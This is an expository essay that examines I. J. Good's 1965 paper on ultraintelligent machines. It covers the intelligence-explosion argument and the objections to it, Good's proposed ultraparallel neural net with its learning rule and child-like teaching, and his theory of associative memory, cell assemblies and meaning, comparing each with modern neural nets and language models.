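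In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky pointed out that a single system can sometimes outdo everything civilisation has achieved on a problem. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero played Go against itself for three days and surpassed all the knowledge of the game that people had accumulated over many generations. One person can also sometimes beat a large group. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online with guidance from four strong players. Yudkowsky suspected that human brains combine badly because speech carries so little information between them.

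These examples refute the general rule that no single mind can beat a civilisation, but they are weaker evidence about designing machines. Go has fixed rules, and a program can play a game against itself in moments and get a definite result. Someone may have to build and train a new machine, then try it on many kinds of work, to find out whether it is better than the old one.

Copying is a more direct way to get from a machine that surpasses people to one that designs better machines. A human engineer takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, and every new one starts from nothing. If people can copy what one machine has learned into another, a thousand machines can all begin with the knowledge of the best. A single machine that surpasses any person then becomes a team of such machines, which can use the same tools as the human team did. But Good thought that even one machine might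 cost more than anyone would pay, so for him a thousand were out of the question. Extra minds also cannot always be put to use. Yudkowsky noted that Intel had not doubled its research staff to bring out chips twice as fast, presumably because some discoveries have to wait for others.

Faster machines can speed up steps that must be done one after another, which extra copies cannot do. Good expected computers to reach a pulse rate about a million times that of the brain, though he didn't conclude that they would think a million times as fast. Yudkowsky imagined researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster but who could do no new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that artificial intelligence might then progress 50 times as fast. His guess implies that only about 2% of the time in such research is now spent on anything other than thinking. If the true figure were 10%, even infinitely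 fast thinkers would speed up the work only tenfold.

Yudkowsky observed that most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep, which suggests that people's thinking is what limits the work. Astronomers and particle physicists, by contrast, use every available minute on their telescopes and accelerators, so thinking twice as fast would help them little. Chip factories also run day and night. This suggests that faster minds would help a lot with designing better programs and rather less with producing better chips.

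Chollet was right that surpassing any one person is not the same as surpassing the organisations that design machines, and Good gave no argument connecting the two. But the bottlenecks Chollet described affect how fast a machine could improve on its own design. They don't show that it never could, particularly once it has the organisation's tools and enough copies of itself to replace its staff.

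### Bowden's objection and the price of ultraintelligence

Good knew of a much simpler objection. B. V. Bowden, a British scientist who had edited one of the first popular books on computers, said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". A speaker at the engineers' meeting where Good gave his New York talk said much the same.

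Good thought this showed that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. He agreed that building a machine with only ordinary intellectual attainments would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost.

Good gave no calculation for this claim. It fits his 1962 remark that matching the baby Newton would cost only slightly more than matching an ordinary baby. It also assumes enormous returns, since doubling the money has to take the machine from the level of an average person to ultraintelligence. In Yudkowsky's "fizzle" scenario, where each step up costs exponentially more, doubling the money would achieve almost nothing. Bowden's point also applies in that scenario, where people build few machines of human ability because humans are cheaper to produce.

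Evidence from brains gives Good's argument mixed support. The brain grew about fourfold over the course of human evolution, and humans have achieved immensely more than chimpanzees, but much of that difference may come from language, which let people pool what they knew and which a species can acquire only once. Good also cited an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human one, and added, "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!" If they aren't, tripling the number of neurons is not enough by itself, and the doubled budget would have to pay for better organisation as well as more parts.

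Good also conceded more than he had to. He could have told Bowden that a machine with only human ability would be worth building if it worked faster than a person, needed no sleep, or could pass on its training by copying. Progress toward ultraintelligence could then begin with machines that were already useful enough to justify their cost, and it would matter less whether double the cost was the right figure.

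### Who designs which machine

In Good's argument, ultraintelligent machines would design all the later machines, but people would have to design the first one, and he did not expect them to do it without help. Until it existed, he thought the best intellectual work would probably come from people and machines working in very close partnership. Other writers called this relationship "symbiotic", but Good preferred "biomechanical".

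Good gave two examples of people working closely with computers. In 1946 the mathematician M. H. A. Newman had suggested to him that a mathematician might use an electronic computer as "rough paper". A chess player could already use one in the same way, and would gain more if programmers designed chess programs for this close cooperation from the start. The machine contributed speed and accuracy in routine calculation, and the person imagination.

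Good did not think this division would last. Much of what looks like imagination in chess is routine to a master, who has seen the idea many times, though an amateur has to invent it. As programmers turned more of the master's routine into instructions, the machine would begin to look imaginative to many observers, and perhaps even to the programmer. Good thought much the same applied to other kinds of thinking. On this account, the machine's share of the work could grow gradually, without the machine acquiring imagination at any particular moment.

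A gradual handover does not fit easily with the sharp change in Good's argument, where people design everything up to the first ultraintelligent machine and nothing afterwards. If the partnership between people and computers keeps improving, they will already be designing better computers together, at an increasing pace, before any machine is ultraintelligent. Ord describes such a path, in which progress begins at the pace of human research, accelerates as machines take over more of the work and shorten each cycle, and continues at the machines' own pace once they do all of it.

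The partnership between people and computers also raises the standard that the machine has to meet. Good's definition compares the machine with an unaided person, but by his own account the best designers of the time would be people with excellent computers. A machine might surpass any person and still design less well than the partnership that produced it. People would then have good reason to help design another generation or two of machines, and it would be an exaggeration to say that machines designed "all" of the later ones. People would become dispensable only when they no longer added anything to what the machines could do alone.

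Good could be confident that the later machines would be better without guessing how they would work. Yudkowsky notes that the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could foresee that it would win but not what moves it would make. If they could have foreseen every move, they would have been at least as good at chess themselves. Similarly, a person who could work out the principles of the later machines would hardly need an ultraintelligent machine to design them. But Deep Blue's programmers had its code when they judged that it would win, while Good had only a definition of an ultraintelligent machine and a guess about what the first one might be made of.

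## The machine Good proposed: parallel artificial neurons taught like a child

Good based his guess about the first ultraintelligent machine on the human brain, though he did not think engineers had to copy all of it. In his 1958 lecture, he called the question of how much to imitate "the 64-million dollar question" and listed fifteen features of the brain that might matter, from the vast number of neurons to the effects of drugs and the fact that people can be psychoanalysed. Another was the very large amount of "parallel working", which by 1965 he thought the machine would probably need too.

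### Why the machine would be ultraparallel

Most computers of the early 1960s carried out one operation at a time. In an *ultraparallel* machine, very many components would work at the same time, as neurons do. Good estimated that the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has about five billion neurons. Each has between 20 and 80 dendrites, the branches that receive signals, and thousands of synapses, the junctions where signals pass from one neuron to another. A speaker at the New York meetings had suggested 300,000 synapses per neuron. However, a computer might be about a million times faster for each pulse.

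Good did not spell out the arithmetic. He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by 1980. If that is a million times as fast as a neuron, each neuron could send about a thousand pulses a second, and five billion neurons could send five trillion, 5,000 times as many as the computer. If every pulse crosses a thousand synapses and the computer has to process each crossing in turn, it is five million times too slow. Most neurons in the cortex actually fire only a few times a second or less, but even at one pulse a second per neuron, the computer would be 5,000 times too slow.

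Another of Good's reasons for proposing a parallel machine concerned memory. He thought a person could learn no more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and an existing machine could already store that many. Finding the right one quickly was harder and seemed likely to require parallel working.

Yet Good doubted whether the machine had to be ultraparallel. Because neurons are unreliable and some die, the brain needs spare capacity, and it might perform far more operations than a machine with dependable parts would need. He thought it "just possible" that such a machine could manage without ultraparallel working, though he disliked the waste of leaving most of its components idle at any moment. He left this doubt out of the paper's conclusions, where he wrote that the first machine "will need to be ultraparallel" and guessed that only a machine with millions of parallel units could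 compete with the brain at recall.

Computer designers did turn to parallel processing, partly because speeds rose more slowly than Good had forecast. Commercial processors reached a billion pulses a second only around 2000, and a few years later their speed levelled off because faster chips ran too hot. A graphics processor used to train language models in 2025 has more than ten thousand simple arithmetic units, so a hundred of them have over a million. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips or more.

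*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay comparing the brain with artificial nets, recounts how nets on graphics processors came to lead most of the main tests of artificial intelligence, including vision, speech recognition and Atari games. It treats this as proof that simple structures with a general ability to learn are a path to general intelligence, and perhaps the only one. Test results can't prove that much, but they do show that parallel hardware made large nets practical.

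Good was also right to doubt that fast, reliable components must match neurons one for one. A modern chip has far fewer arithmetic units than a large net has connections, so each unit handles many connections in turn, very quickly. Idle parts also cost less now. An idle neuron in Good's machine would have been a ten-dollar device, whereas many large language models use only a small fraction of their connection strengths to produce any one word and store the rest as numbers in memory.

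### Radio links and an attached computer

Wiring together five billion neurons with thousands of synapses each would take trillions of connections. Good suggested that many of the machine's elements might instead contain a tiny radio transmitter and receiver. Two neighbouring neurons would be connected if the transmitter of one and the receiver of the other were tuned to the same frequency or nearly the same. The more accurate the tuning, the stronger the connection would be. Each receiver would need many filters to pick up many frequencies, and reinforcement would improve the filters' tuning.

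A badly tuned receiver, for example, would pick up its neighbour faintly at first and clearly after several rounds of reinforcement, without any rewiring. Good wanted each transmitter's range to be small compared with the whole machine, presumably so that neurons in separate regions could use the same frequency without interfering, as mobile phones in separate areas do. Short-range radio would not connect distant parts of the machine, and he did not say what would. He had warned that he would not offer a blueprint, and he said experimenters might even build their first small versions with DNA.

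Nobody has built a large net from radio neurons. In most modern systems, a connection strength is a number in a computer's memory, and learning changes that number. Engineers can therefore change the strength of a connection without rewiring anything, which is what Good wanted from tuning.

Besides the ordinary computer attached to the net, Good wanted a multimillion-dollar information-retrieval installation, which could be fairly slow as long as it stored a lot of information. He thought both were worth having because they would add little to the total cost. In his 1958 lecture, he had compared the division of labour between computer and net to that between the conscious and unconscious mind. The computer would do the kinds of thinking that people had completely analysed, and the net would do the rest.

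This was one of Good's better guesses. By 2025, language models routinely wrote programs, ran them on ordinary computers and searched large collections of documents for facts. But the neural net now runs as a program on digital chips, so both kinds of thinking can be done on the same kind of machine.

### How a connection would learn

In Good's proposed learning rule, each artificial synapse has a limited set of possible strengths. When a synapse is "successfully used", its strength has a small probability of rising one level. After a certain time without use, it has a small probability of falling one level. "Successfully used" means only that the synapse helped to make a neuron fire or to keep it from firing, whether or not the machine got anything right.

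Good added that, in the brain, a strong synapse is less likely than a weak one to strengthen after use and more likely to weaken after disuse. Without some such limit, too many synapses would reach full strength, and a net whose connections are all equally strong has no pattern of strengths in which to store what it has learned.

He gave no probabilities, but invented ones show how the rule works. Suppose that strengths run from 0 to 10 and that time passes in half-second intervals. A synapse of strength *s* has a chance of (10 − *s*) in 100,000 of moving up in an interval when it is used, and a chance of *s* in 100,000 of moving down in an interval when it isn't. If it is used in a fraction *u* of all intervals, its average change per interval is:

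(*u*(10 − *s*) − (1 − *u*)*s*) / 100,000 = (10*u* − *s*) / 100,000

The strength therefore drifts towards 10*u*. A synapse in use half the time settles at around 5, and one in use a tenth of the time at around 1, so its strength becomes a rough record of how often it has been useful to its neuron. The record covers roughly the last 100,000 intervals, or about fourteen hours. If both chances were 10,000 times as great, it would cover only about the last five seconds, so the machine would forget almost everything immediately.

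Good wanted synapses to change strength only rarely when used, because otherwise the strengths would change too quickly for the machine to be of any use. The problem is worse in a machine that keeps many of its parts busy. He guessed that a single thought occupies about a thirtieth of the cortex for about half a second, so each neuron would take part in a thought every fifteen seconds on average, or some 3,800 times in a sixteen-hour day. Synapses could change at every use in a machine that used only a very small fraction of its parts at a time, but Good thought such a machine uneconomical.

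The machine need not learn slowly even if each synapse rarely changes. If a billion synapses take part in one experience and one in 100,000 of them moves up, 10,000 synapses change.

Modern nets mostly learn by *gradient descent*. The designers first choose a measure of error, such as how little probability a language model gave to the word that actually came next. A procedure called backpropagation then works backwards through the net and calculates, for every connection, how much the error would rise or fall if that connection were slightly stronger. Training changes each strength by a small amount in the direction that reduces the error:

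new strength = old strength − *η* × (change in error per unit of strength)

Here *η* (eta), the learning rate, is a small number. Good's rule and gradient descent both keep the average change small, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of a whole step averages to a thousandth of a step. Engineers who store strengths in few digits sometimes combine the two methods with "stochastic rounding", in which a change too small to record has a small probability of becoming a full step. Many engineers also use "weight decay", which shrinks every strength slightly during training, much as disuse weakens Good's synapses.

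The two rules differ more in the direction of the change. Gradient descent can weaken a connection because it contributed to a mistake, whereas Good's rule tends to strengthen a connection that helps a neuron fire, even if the firing led to the wrong answer. For example, when a child calls a dog a cat, all the connections behind the mistake count as "successfully used" and tend to grow stronger.

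Reward and punishment would have to correct this, but Good did not explain how a reward given to the whole machine would reach the particular synapses responsible for its success. The American computer scientist Marvin Minsky had called this the credit-assignment problem in a 1961 survey, which Good cited in 1962. It is probably the most serious gap in Good's plan for the hardware, and backpropagation is useful largely because it fills it.

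### A body and a teacher

Good expected a human to do much of the first machine's teaching, and he wanted to make the teacher's job easier. The machine might have vision, touch and artificial limbs, making it "something of a robot". A teacher can see what a robot is doing and put things in front of it. Good also said the machine would need some kind of input and output, but he did not argue that intelligence requires arms and eyes.

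In the 1962 essay, Good had compared the machine's training to a baby's. It would be taught first by demonstration, with reward and punishment ("positive and negative reinforcement"), and then by talking, again with reinforcement. In 1950, Turing had similarly suggested building a machine like a child's mind and then educating it.

Good's 1965 paper describes how a baby begins to learn language. The baby learns about objects and speech sounds at the same time, and at first treats a word as another property of a thing, like its smell. If the baby says roughly the right word and points in roughly the right direction, the thing is more likely to appear, which is usually pleasant. A child who says "milk", for example, tends to get milk. Good assumed that the brain also has pleasure centres that respond when a sound the baby makes matches one it has just heard, and that parents reward new sounds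 with attention. He thought farm animals might influence the speech sounds of agricultural communities.

A parent can teach a child to talk without having a theory of meaning, and Good thought a teacher could do the same with the machine. The designers would first have to choose the right settings for the net and connect it properly to its senses and limbs. Good wanted the machine to become fluent in ordinary language so that the teacher could instruct it quickly and it could later instruct the teacher.

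A large language model learns mostly without a teacher of this kind. It begins by predicting the next word in trillions of words of text, and gradient descent adjusts its connections after each batch. Reinforcement usually comes later, when people compare the model's answers or a program checks whether a calculation is right, and training makes the better answers more likely. Training still uses both of Good's methods, demonstration and reinforcement, but most of the demonstrations are text that people wrote for one another rather than to teach a machine.

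Children become fluent after hearing perhaps tens of millions of words, a tiny fraction of the text used to train a large language model. Good's plan required a net that could learn from about as much experience as one patient teacher can provide, and nobody has yet built a machine that learns to talk as well as a child from so little.

### The intelligence of an ape

Good thought the earliest part of a child's education would be the hardest to reproduce. He considered a baby's ability to become familiar with the world more remarkable than anything later in its intellectual development, even though lower animals do nearly as well. Good concluded that, if he was right, most of the struggle would be building "a machine with the intelligence of an ape".

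Good had said much the same about a small lizard in 1962. An ape is much harder to match, since it handles objects, learns from its companions and solves new problems. Good did not explain the change, but in both versions most of the difficulty lies in building a machine that matches the animal. This helps explain why he thought doubling the cost of a machine of ordinary human ability might be enough to reach ultraintelligence.

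Machines have since learned these skills in a different order. By 2026, language models could write fluent essays, translate and solve difficult mathematical problems, though most had never controlled a robotic hand. Neural nets also controlled robots that could fold laundry and sort objects, but no robot could match an ape at climbing an unfamiliar tree or working out how to open a strange fruit. The roboticist Hans Moravec remarked in the 1980s that it is often easier to give machines adult reasoning than the perception and movement of a one-year-old.

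Good was right that an animal's familiarity with the physical world is very hard to reproduce, but wrong to expect that machines would need it before they could use language well. He may have overlooked how much of this knowledge people had already written down. A model trained on thousands of descriptions of dropped cups can predict what will probably happen to the next one without any physical experience of cups.

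Whether an ultraintelligent machine would still need an ape's abilities depends partly on what counts as intellectual. Good's definition requires the machine to surpass people at designing machines, though not to climb trees. Engineers learn a lot about how parts jam, bend and wear out by handling them. A machine might learn this from drawings, measurements and simulations, or it might need a workshop and something like hands.

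### Trading money for ingenuity

At ten dollars each, Good's $100 billion would have paid for ten billion artificial neurons, the number he gave for the human brain in a 1958 lecture. That lecture put the whole nervous system at about a hundred billion neurons, so simulating "a whole man", which in 1965 he hoped to do, would have cost ten times as much. Modern counts put the brain alone at about 86 billion. The ten dollars also had to cover each neuron's connections, which leaves only a cent per connection if a neuron has a thousand of them.

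Good thought a better design might bring the price down, since "money and complication can be traded for ingenuity in design". He suggested that a well-designed machine with 10<sup>9</sup> components might be capable of learning its way to ultraintelligence, and so might a much more carelessly designed one with 10<sup>13</sup>. (A widely available online transcription drops the superscripts and gives these numbers as "109" and "1013".) The better design would therefore need 10,000 times fewer components. If a component cost as much as a neuron, the well-designed machine would cost $10 billion and the carelessly designed one $100 trillion. Even $10 billion was about 36 times as much as Good thought anyone might provide.

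The idea that a careless design could work came partly from Ashby, who thought that a very wide class of machines might behave intelligently if they had enough connections and enough possible states. In 1958, Good had argued for leaving part of the design to chance, because a large enough random net would contain every smaller network the machine could ever need, while a planned one might leave some out. He recommended pseudo-random connections, which look random but come from a repeatable procedure, so that all the machines would start out identical. Modern programmers do something similar when they lay out a net in regular layers but set its initial connection strengths with pseudo-random numbers, partly so that they can repeat an experiment exactly.

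It was less clear where the ingenuity would come from, because nobody knew which features of the brain mattered. Good proposed experiments on an artificial net 50 neurons thick and 10,000 by 10,000 across, five billion neurons in all, his figure for the cortex. He expected researchers to try smaller nets first. But he reported in a note to the 1962 essay that R. A. Fairthorne, an expert on information retrieval, had warned him that small nets might be very misleading. Fairthorne compared the problem to scale effects in mechanical engineering, where a small model can behave differently from the full-sized machine.

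Today's developers train small nets and extrapolate from the results to a large one. They can usually predict the large net's average error quite well, but predicting when it will acquire a particular skill is much harder. Fairthorne's warning therefore still holds for skills, which were what Good cared about.

Later attempts to simulate brains suggest that the number of neurons was not the main obstacle. National Geographic's *Will we ever simulate the brain* describes a model that Eugene Izhikevich of the Brain Corporation helped to build, which had 100 billion neurons, ten times as many as Good planned. Izhikevich was convinced that people could also reproduce a real brain's anatomy and connections. According to the article, this alone would be like simulating a dead brain in an empty vat, because a living brain is full of electrical activity and interacts with the world through a body.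 Good's plan at least provided for both, since his net would keep changing and would control a robot body.

Good's guess about what people would pay for such work was fairly close. The Human Brain Project, a European attempt to simulate the brain in a computer, arranged about a billion euros in funding over ten years, according to Scientific American's *Big Neuroscience*. Allowing for inflation, that is somewhat less than the £100 million Good guessed. The project ended in 2023 without a working simulation of a whole human brain.

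Copying a particular brain also involves work that Good left out of his cost estimate. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, researchers would have to record the brain's activity and reconstruct its wiring before they could model it, and only a few hundred people in the world are working on the problem. Good's plan required neither the recording nor the reconstruction, because he meant to teach a new neural net from the beginning.

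The developers of language models also train new nets, whose designs are much simpler than the cortex and repeat the same kind of layer many times. The largest have hundreds of billions of connection strengths or more. If each strength counts as a component, these nets fall between Good's ingenious machine and his careless one, although he was probably thinking of components as expensive as neurons. Companies pay for these nets because they are useful well short of ultraintelligence, so raising the money has been easier than Good feared.

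## The machine Good proposed: memory by association and the storage of meaning

A net of five billion artificial neurons would still need a way to find one thing it had learned among millions of others. Good thought human recall was close to magic, and that simulating it would be "a big step toward ultraintelligence". Computers of the early 1960s normally fetched an item by its numbered address, so a program had to have the number. People have *associative memory*, which retrieves an item from clues related to its content. For example, someone who has forgotten a former neighbour's name can often recall it from just the facts that she played the cello and lived in Mill Street.

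### Recall as the weighing of clues

Good compared recall to a search in a library where readers ask for documents by listing index terms. His ideal system would estimate the probability that each document was the one the reader wanted, then hand the documents over in order, the most probable first. It might stop after ten, or once the probabilities of the documents handed over added up to more than 0.95. In the brain, clues correspond to index terms and memories to documents.

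Good thought the brain must search all its memories at once, much as someone in a theatre asks whether there is a doctor in the house, because neurons are too slow to go through them one by one. He also cited the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot's explanation of word frequencies, which requires the effort of finding a word to grow only with the logarithm of its frequency rank. The thousandth most common word would then take three times as much effort to find as the tenth, whereas a search down a list would take a hundred times as much. This logarithmic growth is weaker evidence for a simultaneous search than the slowness of neurons is, because a one-at-a-time search through a well-organised index also takes logarithmic time.

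The calculation itself is Bayes's theorem, written so that the evidence adds up:

log P(memory, given the clues) = log P(memory) + information from each clue + interaction terms

P(memory) is the prior probability that this memory is the right one, before any clue arrives. The information from a clue is the logarithm of its *association factor*, the number by which that clue alone multiplies the probability. Good liked the additive form because each term might correspond to a physical bond between memory traces.

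Suppose the neighbour's name has a prior probability of 0.001. The cello clue multiplies this by 50 and the Mill Street clue by 10. The two clues are independent, so the interaction terms are zero and the probability becomes 0.001 × 50 × 10 = 0.5. In logarithms to base 10, the sum is −3 + 1.7 + 1 = −0.3. A colleague's name comes up far more often and has a prior probability of 0.01, but the cello clue only doubles this and the Mill Street clue makes no difference, so the probability becomes 0.01 × 2 × 1 = 0.02. The neighbour's name is now 25 times as probable as the colleague's, although its prior probability was only a tenth as large.

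Clues are rarely independent. If the second clue had been that the neighbour owned a cello bow, it might have had a factor of 10 by itself, but it would add nothing once we knew that she plays the cello. The true probability would stay at 0.05, and an interaction term would have to cancel the extra factor of 10. Multiplying factors as if the clues were independent can even give a probability above 1, which is impossible. A third clue with a factor of 3 would raise the neighbour's 0.5 to 1.5, so three such clues cannot all be independent.

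Clues can also be worth more together than separately. Good's example came from chess, where two bishops are worth more than twice as much as one because between them they cover squares of both colours.

The theory fits some familiar experiences of remembering. When we recall a neighbour's name, other facts come to mind with it, such as the colour of the neighbour's front door, and these often make us certain the name is right, even if it was very hard to recall. A wrong name brings wrong clues to mind, and Good thought these could block the right name for several seconds, or longer if the person panics.

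### Why a word should occupy millions of neurons

To use the formula, a machine needs the association factors. Good put an educated person's vocabulary at about 30,000 words, which gives 30,000 × 29,999 / 2, or about 450 million, pairs before counting any interactions. There are about 4.5 trillion sets of three words. No practicable sample of language would be large enough to measure even the pairwise associations by counting how often words occur together.

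Even once the numbers had been obtained, Good thought it hardly practical to keep 450 million of them immediately accessible in a conventional machine. The machine could instead list, for each word, only the words strongly associated with it. But to recall a word from five clues, it would have to compare five lists, often very long ones, which would be slow.

A net with one artificial neuron per word would avoid the lists, but it would need a fibre in each direction between every two neurons, or about 900 million fibres. Almost all of this expensive equipment would be idle at any moment. Good therefore preferred *distributed memory*, in which each word involves many neurons and each neuron helps to represent many words. The psychologist Karl Lashley had argued from experiments that any act of recall involves millions of neurons.

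To estimate how many neurons a word should have, Good returned to a passage in his 1958 lecture, in which he had rejected the idea of "one concept, one neuron". The passage concerns *superimposed coding*, a way of indexing documents on punched cards. Each document has one card with *N* positions. Each index term has *v* positions, chosen at random, and the librarian punches the positions of every term that applies to the document. Some holes serve for more than one term.

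For example, on a card with 1,000 positions, each term might be assigned 34 of them. The card for a document with 20 terms has about half its positions punched. To find everything about ferries, the librarian pulls out the cards with holes in all 34 ferry positions. Since each position has roughly an even chance of being punched, a card on another subject has about a one in 17 billion chance of having all 34 by accident. If cards had only 100 positions and each term had three, about one card in ten would come out by mistake.

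Good took the best card to be one with half its positions punched, because that allows the greatest variety of patterns. A given position escapes one term with probability 1 − *v*/*N*, and escapes all *m* terms with probability (1 − *v*/*N*)<sup>*m*</sup>. Setting this equal to a half gives:

*v*/*N* = 1 − 2<sup>−1/*m*</sup>

Good chose 20 for *m* because he considered the game of twenty questions reasonably fair. This gives 1 − 2<sup>−1/20</sup> = 0.034, or about a thirtieth. By analogy, a word would occupy about a thirtieth of the cortex, or about 170 million of its five billion neurons.

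Good called this not much better than a guess. The answer depends heavily on the number of questions, and would be a fifteenth with ten questions and about a fifty-eighth with forty. The condition that half the holes be punched also does not hold in his own theory, where one word at a time dominates the cortex, so far fewer than half the neurons are active.

Neurons also use energy whenever they fire. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that this energy use may allow less than 1% of cortical neurons to be substantially active at once. Good's figure of one thirtieth is probably several times too high for a brain, but his argument against a single neuron for each word does not depend on it.

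### How one thought selects the next

Good took his account of what those neurons do from a theory that the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb published in 1949. In Hebb's theory, a *cell assembly* is a large group of neurons that become active together and embody one element of thought, such as a word or a familiar phrase. It stays active for about half a second, with signals circulating inside it.

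Hebb at first assumed no mechanism to stop an assembly from spreading. The psychologist Peter Milner pointed out that, without inhibition, assemblies would grow until one filled the whole cortex. He proposed that neurons tend to inhibit their neighbours. In the version Good adopted, an active assembly suppresses activity in the rest of the cortex so that no other assembly can take over. Good added a central control, in the older part of the brain beneath the cortex, which sends out more inhibition as the cortex becomes more active. He compared it to the control of an atomic reactor and proposed the same arrangement for the artificial net, which would be shaped like an umbrella.

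Good's main addition to Hebb's theory was the *subassembly*, a smaller and more tightly connected part of an assembly that can stay active after the whole has broken up. In his account, a thought occurs when an assembly fires and dominates the cortex for half a second. The assembly then tires and breaks up, but some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds, so subassemblies from the last twenty or so thoughts are active together. They also belong to other assemblies, and the next assembly to fire is the one that receives the most support from them, the senses and the central control.

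The subassemblies that two assemblies share thus act as an association factor. If each assembly takes up a random thirtieth of the cortex, two unrelated assemblies share about a nine-hundredth of the cortex, or 5.6 million neurons. When the two assemblies fire close together in time, the connections among these shared neurons become slightly stronger, and the neurons begin to form subassemblies. Six assemblies would share only about seven neurons, and seven would share less than one on average. Good concluded that the brain could represent interactions among at most about six or seven thoughts. He did not think this a serious handicap, because statisticians usually ignore such high-order interactions.

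Shared subassemblies could also correct for clues that overlap. Suppose that two recent thoughts left behind subassemblies that support the neighbour's name, with strengths of 30 and 20, and that subassemblies with a strength of 5 belong to both. The total support is 30 + 20 − 5 = 45, because the shared subassemblies count only once. This rule handles the cello and its bow, but it cannot represent the two bishops, because two clues together can never give more support than the sum of their separate strengths. Good did not mention this difficulty. A neuron that fires only when its input passes a threshold might solve it, since two weak inputs could together make the neuron fire when neither could alone.

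Good also noted that the logarithm of a probability is negative, and that a connection in the brain would need some awkward adjustment to represent a negative strength. He therefore slightly preferred to measure how much one event tends to cause another, using the probability that the second event fails to happen. In his example of a firing squad, if one marksman's shot halves the victim's chance of escape and another's divides it by five, the two together divide it by ten, provided they are independent causes. The logarithms of 2 and 5 are positive, and they add up to the logarithm of 10.

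### Reciting pi

Good tested the theory on people who can recite hundreds of digits of pi, such as the mathematician A. C. Aitken and the songwriter Tom Lehrer. Suppose a reciter has ten assemblies, one for each digit. The last digit alone cannot determine the next, because in 3.14159 the digit 1 is followed first by 4 and then by 5. But if no string of six digits occurs twice in the first 500, the last six digits always determine the next one. For example, 5 follows 415926.

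The reciter's brain must therefore keep track of the last six digits and their order. In Good's account, each digit's assembly leaves behind several subassemblies that die out one after another. If many of the subassemblies for 6 are still active but only a few of those for 4, then 6 was recited more recently than 4. Each string of six digits leaves a different set of subassemblies active, so that set can select the next digit.

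The account predicts that if Aitken recited more and more slowly, he would lose his place at some speed, because the subassemblies would die out before he had finished with them. Good noted that this speed would give information about how many subassemblies there are and how long they last.

The theory works less well for strings that repeat a digit. When 1 fires again, all its subassemblies become active, which erases the record of when it fired before. The string 415926 has no repeated digit, but that is true of only about 15% of six-digit strings. The surviving subassemblies would usually still narrow the choice considerably, and Good thought a calculating prodigy probably had an assembly for each of the hundred pairs of digits, which would make repetitions much rarer. With one assembly per digit, though, the theory does not explain even the first six digits of pi, which include two 1s.

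### Ferries, buses and fares

Counting how often words occur together does not help estimate the association between words that have never occurred together. Good's example was "ferry" and "fare". Someone who has never thought of them together can immediately see that they are related in the same way as "bus" and "fare", and could reasonably guess that the association is about as strong.

Good explained this by *clumps*, groups of words that tend to occur with the same other words. "Bus" and "ferry" both occur with "passenger", "ticket" and "timetable", so they belong to one clump even if they never appear in the same sentence. A machine can then use what it has learned about "bus" as an estimate for "ferry". He called the search for clumps "botryology", and he thought a neural net might do it faster than a conventional computer because it could work on many words at once.

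In the net, an active assembly would slightly arouse the assemblies most closely associated with it, which would slightly arouse others. A whole clump could become faintly active without any of its members firing. If this happened often enough, a new assembly would form to represent the clump. A clump that included buses and ferries, for example, might produce an assembly for "vehicle", and having the word would help the assembly to form. Since people are not conscious of this faint activity, the new idea would seem like "a flash of inspiration". Good thought that making this mechanism work was one of the most vital problems in designing the machine. He suspected that the brain carries out part of this process during sleep, when no dominant assembly suppresses the half-formed ones, and that the machine too might benefit from periods of rest.

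Clumps can also lead to false inferences. The reasoning that gives a ferry a fare would also give it wheels, since "bus" is associated with "wheel" too. People can tell which properties of a bus a ferry is likely to share because they know that passengers pay fares and that wheels are for roads. A clump records only that "bus" and "ferry" occur with similar words. More experience would correct the mistake about wheels, but the method was meant to work without that experience.

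### Meaning as a change in what comes next

Good needed a physical form for meaning if the machine was to have any. He proposed that a statement's meaning for a person is the difference it makes to that person's later thoughts. In the brain, this difference would consist of the subassemblies that the statement leaves behind, especially the longest-lasting ones.

He also gave a formula. Take every assembly that might fire next, after every possible sequence of earlier thoughts and in every state of mind. For each case, compare the probability that the assembly fires if the person has been told the statement with the probability if the person has been told that it is false:

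log [P(next thought, if told it is true) / P(next thought, if told it is false)]

The whole collection of these values represents the meaning. Suppose a traveller at a harbour hears that the last ferry has been cancelled. The chance that she next thinks of a hotel is 0.2, but it would have been 0.02 if she had heard that the ferry was running. The value for "hotel" is therefore log 10, which is 1 in base 10. If the chance for "island" drops from 0.3 to 0.1, its value is about −0.5. The opposite statement, that the ferry is running, has the same values with the signs reversed, as one would want from a negation.

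Good rejected the comparison that might seem more natural, between her thoughts after hearing the statement and her thoughts if she had heard nothing, because the result depends on what she already believed. If she had seen the cancellation on a notice, hearing about it would barely change her thoughts, but the sentence would still mean what it meant to everyone else.

The formula covers everything a statement brings to mind, including a memory of seasickness. Good accepted this because he wanted to define meaning for a particular person or machine. He suggested that one might get closer to literal meaning by including only literal-minded people and robots, but anyone choosing them would already need some idea of what literal meaning is. No one could measure the formula's values in practice, because there are far too many combinations of thoughts and states of mind.

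### The saving from storing a meaning once

Good argued that storing meaning reduces the load on memory. People often remember for years what a speech was about but forget its wording within minutes. He saw the step from words to meaning as the last stage in a process that begins with sound. A listener replaces a slightly blurred sound with a word, then replaces the words with their meaning, and has less to store and handle at each stage.

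Good estimated the saving by supposing that there are a hundred ways to state each fact and that a brain stores each of them separately. Storing only the meaning would reduce a hundred items to one. The saving on associations would be larger, because linking every version of one fact to every version of a related fact takes 10,000 links instead of one. Good admitted that a hundred was a pure guess. With ten versions, the savings would be tenfold and a hundredfold, which would still make semantics useful to an engineer on a tight budget.

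The calculation leaves out the work of recognising that two sentences mean the same thing. This work must be done for each new sentence, and it may be most of the work of understanding language. Good considered having the machine translate every sentence into a standard language, but he thought such a language would be extremely difficult to design and might even require an ultraintelligent machine to design it. He hoped that a neural net would learn to manage without a standard language, as children do.

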